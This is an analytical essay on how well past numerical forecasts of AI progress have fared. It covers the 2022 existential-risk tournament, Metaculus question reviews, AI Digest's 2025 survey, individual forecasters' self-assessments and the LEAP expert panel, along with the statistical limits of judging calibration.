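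Groups can also share a cause that nobody listed. The paper *ForecastBench* (2024) acknowledges that its statistical tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate the differences between models. Its questions cover many fields, which offers some reassurance. An AI ledger can't rely on this, because the overall pace of progress probably affects most of its entries. The best protection is to start a new set of forecasts each year for several years, so that no single surprise dominates the record.

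### What a good score leaves open

Even hundreds of well-calibrated entries from several years are mainly evidence about a forecaster's skill at forecasts of the same kind. Most AI entries with outcomes so far looked ahead a year or two, and Paleka and colleagues note that success over short periods may not carry over to longer ones. Someone can forecast next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, but a forecast for 2040 also depends on whether the trend continues and on how people respond.

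Long-range forecasts can change substantially within a year, and a one-year record is too short to test the change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes two surveys, a year apart, that asked experts when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. No record of settled forecasts can yet show which survey was closer to the truth, and the report lists this lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

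Calibration is also hard to check for rare events. If a forecaster gives 70 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the record looks perfect. But the true chance of each could be as high as 4%, since there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them happened. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster. A catastrophe that can happen only once will never produce a frequency to compare with its forecast, so the case for any particular probability has to rest on other evidence.

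A score also covers only the forecasts entered in the ledger. Someone with excellent numerical forecasts may also write essays claiming that AI will "soon" transform science, or that a certain law would make AI safer. The first claim has no probability or deadline. The second is about cause and effect, and a forecast of whether the law will pass doesn't test it.

A forecaster who extends trends will look well calibrated until the rate of progress changes, and may then be wrong on many forecasts at once. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which would be such a change if correct. A record that ends before the change can't show how quickly the forecaster would notice it.

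### When a modest record is better than none

People who use forecasts can fairly reply that they have to rely on someone, and that a modest record is better than none. Small records are good at exposing large errors. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 90% chance each, and nine happen. A reader who initially thought it equally likely that such events happen 90% or 60% of the time should now be about 91% confident in the 90% figure. If the alternative had been 80% instead of 60%, the same record would raise that confidence only from 50% to 59%.

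The reply therefore holds when the choice is between a roughly trustworthy forecaster and a wildly overconfident one, which may be the choice readers most often face with public claims about AI. It also requires that the new question be similar to the old ones and that the record be complete, since a record that leaves out the misses can be worse than no record at all.

For distant questions, Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, without depending on a precise probability. They think some inputs, such as trends in computing power, are still informative enough to guide near-term action. A year of good benchmark forecasts makes someone's arguments about 2040 worth hearing, but gives little reason to trust the percentage attached to them.

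## What scored records of AI forecasts have found

Several groups have compared numerical forecasts about AI with what happened. They found errors in both directions, although people often sum up the results by saying that forecasters underestimate AI. Benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 were too low, as were forecasts of AI companies' revenue for 2025. But the people who underestimated revenue also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, and some well-informed forecasters expected higher benchmark scores than models achieved.

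### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four AI results surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given each result.

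| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raise all four scores, and if the results count as one event, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

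The forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it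 beat the trend formula.

The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple formulas do well on such questions. Similar scores over the whole set are also weak evidence about who understands AI, because results on questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices could mask the experts' advantage on the four AI results.

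The institute had hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserve more trust, so it compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

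### Older forecasts of benchmarks and computing

The MATH benchmark had already surprised people before the tournament. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt discussed forecasts of the best score by 2025. The forecasters' median was 52%, at a time when the best model scored 6.9%. Steinhardt had expected the test to stay hard, so their forecast made him expect faster progress. The forecast was still far too low. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

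That page also shows a community median of 95%, but forecasters could update their numbers until the day the question resolved, so this median can't be compared with a forecast made in 2021.

In 2023, Metaculus staff reviewed all the site's resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones. They averaged each forecast's score over the time it stood. The table compares a baseline that uses no information about the subject with the crowd's forecasts and with a version of those forecasts that gives more weight to people with good track records. For numerical questions, the baseline assigns equal probability to every value in the permitted range.

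| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted version | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The crowd's skill was therefore 0.17 on yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on numerical ones. Metaculus was replying to a claim that its AI forecasts were near chance, which rested on a Brier score of 0.237 for a smaller selection of questions. The staff were right that 0.207 is better than a coin flip, but that is a weak test, and they didn't compare the crowd with a trend line. They also calculated that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score doesn't show that the crowd was badly calibrated. An outside review, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, did find overconfidence on one group of questions, with surprises in both directions.

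Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether the crowd's forecasts were consistently too high or too low. His employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. For each of those 69, he found where the result fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd expects neither too much nor too little, results should fall in the top tenth as often as in any other tenth.

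The forecasts showed no overall bias across all 69 questions because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Prieto analyzed the questions by subject and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

Prieto doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress. Some concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others asked for the number of new papers over six months, which may depend on conference dates. Most of the forecasts also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI companies earned much less and fewer people followed benchmarks. The accuracy of a human crowd in 2023 is also a poor guide to the best forecasts available now, because AI systems took first, second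 and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's 421 respondents were an unusual group. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

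Respondents forecast five benchmarks, four OpenAI risk ratings, the combined revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem. Two of the benchmarks were RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a strong human solution scores 1, and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

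| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
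| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Epoch AI concluded that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right, with Cybench the exception. Its analysis gave OSWorld's result as 66.3%, which it called fairly close to the forecast of 60%. A later correction raised the result to 72.6%, which weakened the conclusion. Two of the five median forecasts were therefore too low, OSWorld's by 13 points and Cybench's by 20. OSWorld is also an unreliable measure, because an update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks.

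The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Respondents had argued that coding suits models trained to reason, that companies work hard to raise their scores on this test, and that scores usually approach the ceiling quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks, so the median forecast required one model to solve more than all of them combined. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, since it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's audit later found faulty checks in about 16% of the tasks, so the faults may explain more of the gap than Epoch AI thought.

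Respondents' revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point. Its $4.7 billion baseline included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Respondents forecast $16 billion, or 3.4 times the baseline. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and the underestimate of growth for another 1.4. Epoch AI's reading of respondents' explanations supports this, since many respondents extrapolated from past growth rates.

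Repeating the latest poll on public concern would have been much more accurate than the median forecast. Public concern was the only one of the seven quantities for which assuming no change would have worked better. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number without much thought, although a few expected job losses to alarm the public.

Three of the four risk ratings had outcomes. Respondents put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Respondents' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous, but the final results count it as a yes. Under the earlier plan the average would have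 been 0.14, so this one disputed resolution determines whether respondents did better or worse than always answering 50%.

### One forecaster's own marks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the survey. She submitted her answers on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. When she graded them a year later, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, for which she had forecast about $17 billion.

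She first blamed a misreading of the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by 12. She had thought it meant revenue for the whole year, which did turn out close to $17 billion, and a lenient grader might have given her a hit on that basis. She rejected the excuse because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was already annualized, by the growth she expected. She would have made the same forecast under either reading.

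AI 2027 made similar errors, overestimating SWE-bench Verified scores and slightly underestimating OpenAI's revenue. Cotra notes that this is the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. She felt she had made those usual mistakes in earlier years but had no written forecasts to check.

### Finding overconfidence before the results

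In November 2024, the computer scientist Carlini invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts covering 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*, 2024). He was able to analyse the forecasts in February 2025, long before anyone could grade them, because he had asked for ranges that readers were 90% sure would contain the result.

Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked how highly an AI would rank in a programming contest and found that the ranges people gave overlapped so little that at most half of the respondents could be right. Anyone could have given a range from 0 to 100. To see how this can happen, suppose four people give ranges of 10 to 30, 20 to 40, 60 to 80 and 70 to 90. No result can fall inside more than two of these ranges, so at least half the group will be wrong.

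Carlini reports the same overconfidence across all his questions. One such question wouldn't prove that people are overconfident in general, because a well-calibrated group can be badly split on one subject and do better on others. But if no possible result would fall inside 90% of the ranges on any question, the average share of ranges that contain the result must also be below 90%. The method can't identify which respondents are overconfident, and some may have excellent ranges. Carlini's complaint applies equally to people who expect mass unemployment soon and people who think language models will never be useful.

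AI Digest's respondents seem much better calibrated. About 77% of their 906 valid ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80%. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and the survey gave them recent scores to start from. Only about 40% of those who answered a question also gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful respondents. The ranges also cover only seven results, so one different outcome, such as slower revenue growth, could have changed the percentage noticeably.

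### Forecasts for 2026 so far

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. Many of its questions have distant deadlines. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. But two of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be checked against what happened.

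In late 2025, experts in the LEAP survey forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

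The forecast was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The standard error of the score is 12 points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The rules also favour high results, because new sets of problems appear regularly and only the best score counts, so a forecaster should have allowed for a lucky set.

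The other forecast concerned METR's time horizon for 80% success. The highest value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That value already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the other two.

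The outcome of a third LEAP question may be disputed. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. The institute reported likely parity that July, but Dominus and the company Good Judgment dispute how much that result shows. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment had also objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" than its full report did.

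LEAP's wording can also make its long-range answers hard to interpret. The institute sometimes asks what the panel will later conclude, instead of what will happen, so that it has something to score. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread one long question of this kind as a simple question about AI progress. The institute corrected its description of the answers but said that its main findings stood. In LEAP's AGI forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but that agreement depends on how cautious the panelists are as well as on AI progress.

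AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 25 January as the closing date and lists subjects including benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Final results won't be available until the year ends.

In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance each of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she put at 20% each, so she expected about five successes in total. In her mid-year check, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted two clear successes by 13 August, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. AI had probably managed a simple visual novel too. The result of the mathematics paper task was in dispute, and it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party.

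She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone can't support that, because five successes spread evenly over the year would put about three before mid-August, and she had between two and five, depending on how the doubtful cases are scored. Her impression may still be right, since it also draws on how close AI seems to the remaining tasks. She adds that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

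### Why the records disagree

Whether forecasts turn out too high or too low depends heavily on which questions are asked. In 2022 the same participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Prieto found opposite errors about benchmarks and computing in one tournament, and AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern in the same questionnaire. Because the same people made these opposite errors at the same time, neither the type of respondent nor the date can explain the difference.

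In AI Digest's survey, the two large underestimates were on benchmarks where the highest known scores were 35% or lower, and the one overestimate was on a benchmark where o3 had already scored 71.7%. A low score leaves more room for a surprise upwards. Choosing new, difficult benchmarks for a survey may therefore make underestimates more likely, though five benchmarks are too few to test this.

Who is asked seems to affect the size of the errors more than their direction. The Olympiad gold is the best example, because several groups forecast roughly the same event in 2022. Superforecasters gave it 2.3%, Paul Christiano 8%, the tournament's experts 8.6%, Eliezer Yudkowsky at least 16% and Manifold's traders about 40%. All the recorded numbers are below 50%. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected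 them later. This is a good reason not to conclude from accurate benchmark forecasts that such machines are on track for 2030, the survey's median date. AI Futures Project remarks that accurate forecasts would "naively" suggest this.

In that survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right partly because it combined two groups with opposite errors. With more early respondents, the survey could have been another example of people underestimating AI.

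People who answered after o3 was announced had an advantage in the ranking. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had answered before the announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and 8th among these early respondents, so only eight of the top 41 had answered early, compared with about 14 if early respondents had been represented proportionally. Cotra's third place is therefore more impressive than it looks, because she answered without knowing about o3.

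It is harder to explain why benchmark forecasts were better in the 2025 survey than in the 2022 tournament. The tournament's participants looked about three years ahead, while AI Digest's respondents looked one year ahead, made their forecasts when models were already much better, and were more excited about AI. Any of these differences could account for the better forecasts. LEAP's experts looked about a year ahead at the end of 2025 and were still too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, which suggests that a short deadline is not enough to make forecasts accurate.

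LEAP could separate some of these causes by asking the same people the same questions every year. It has begun with a question about AI's impact by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. It is too early to know whether either group raised its forecast enough.

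Raising every AI forecast to make up for past underestimates is a crude correction. In AI Digest's survey, it would have improved the forecasts for revenue, Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. A small increase would have made little difference to the forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath.
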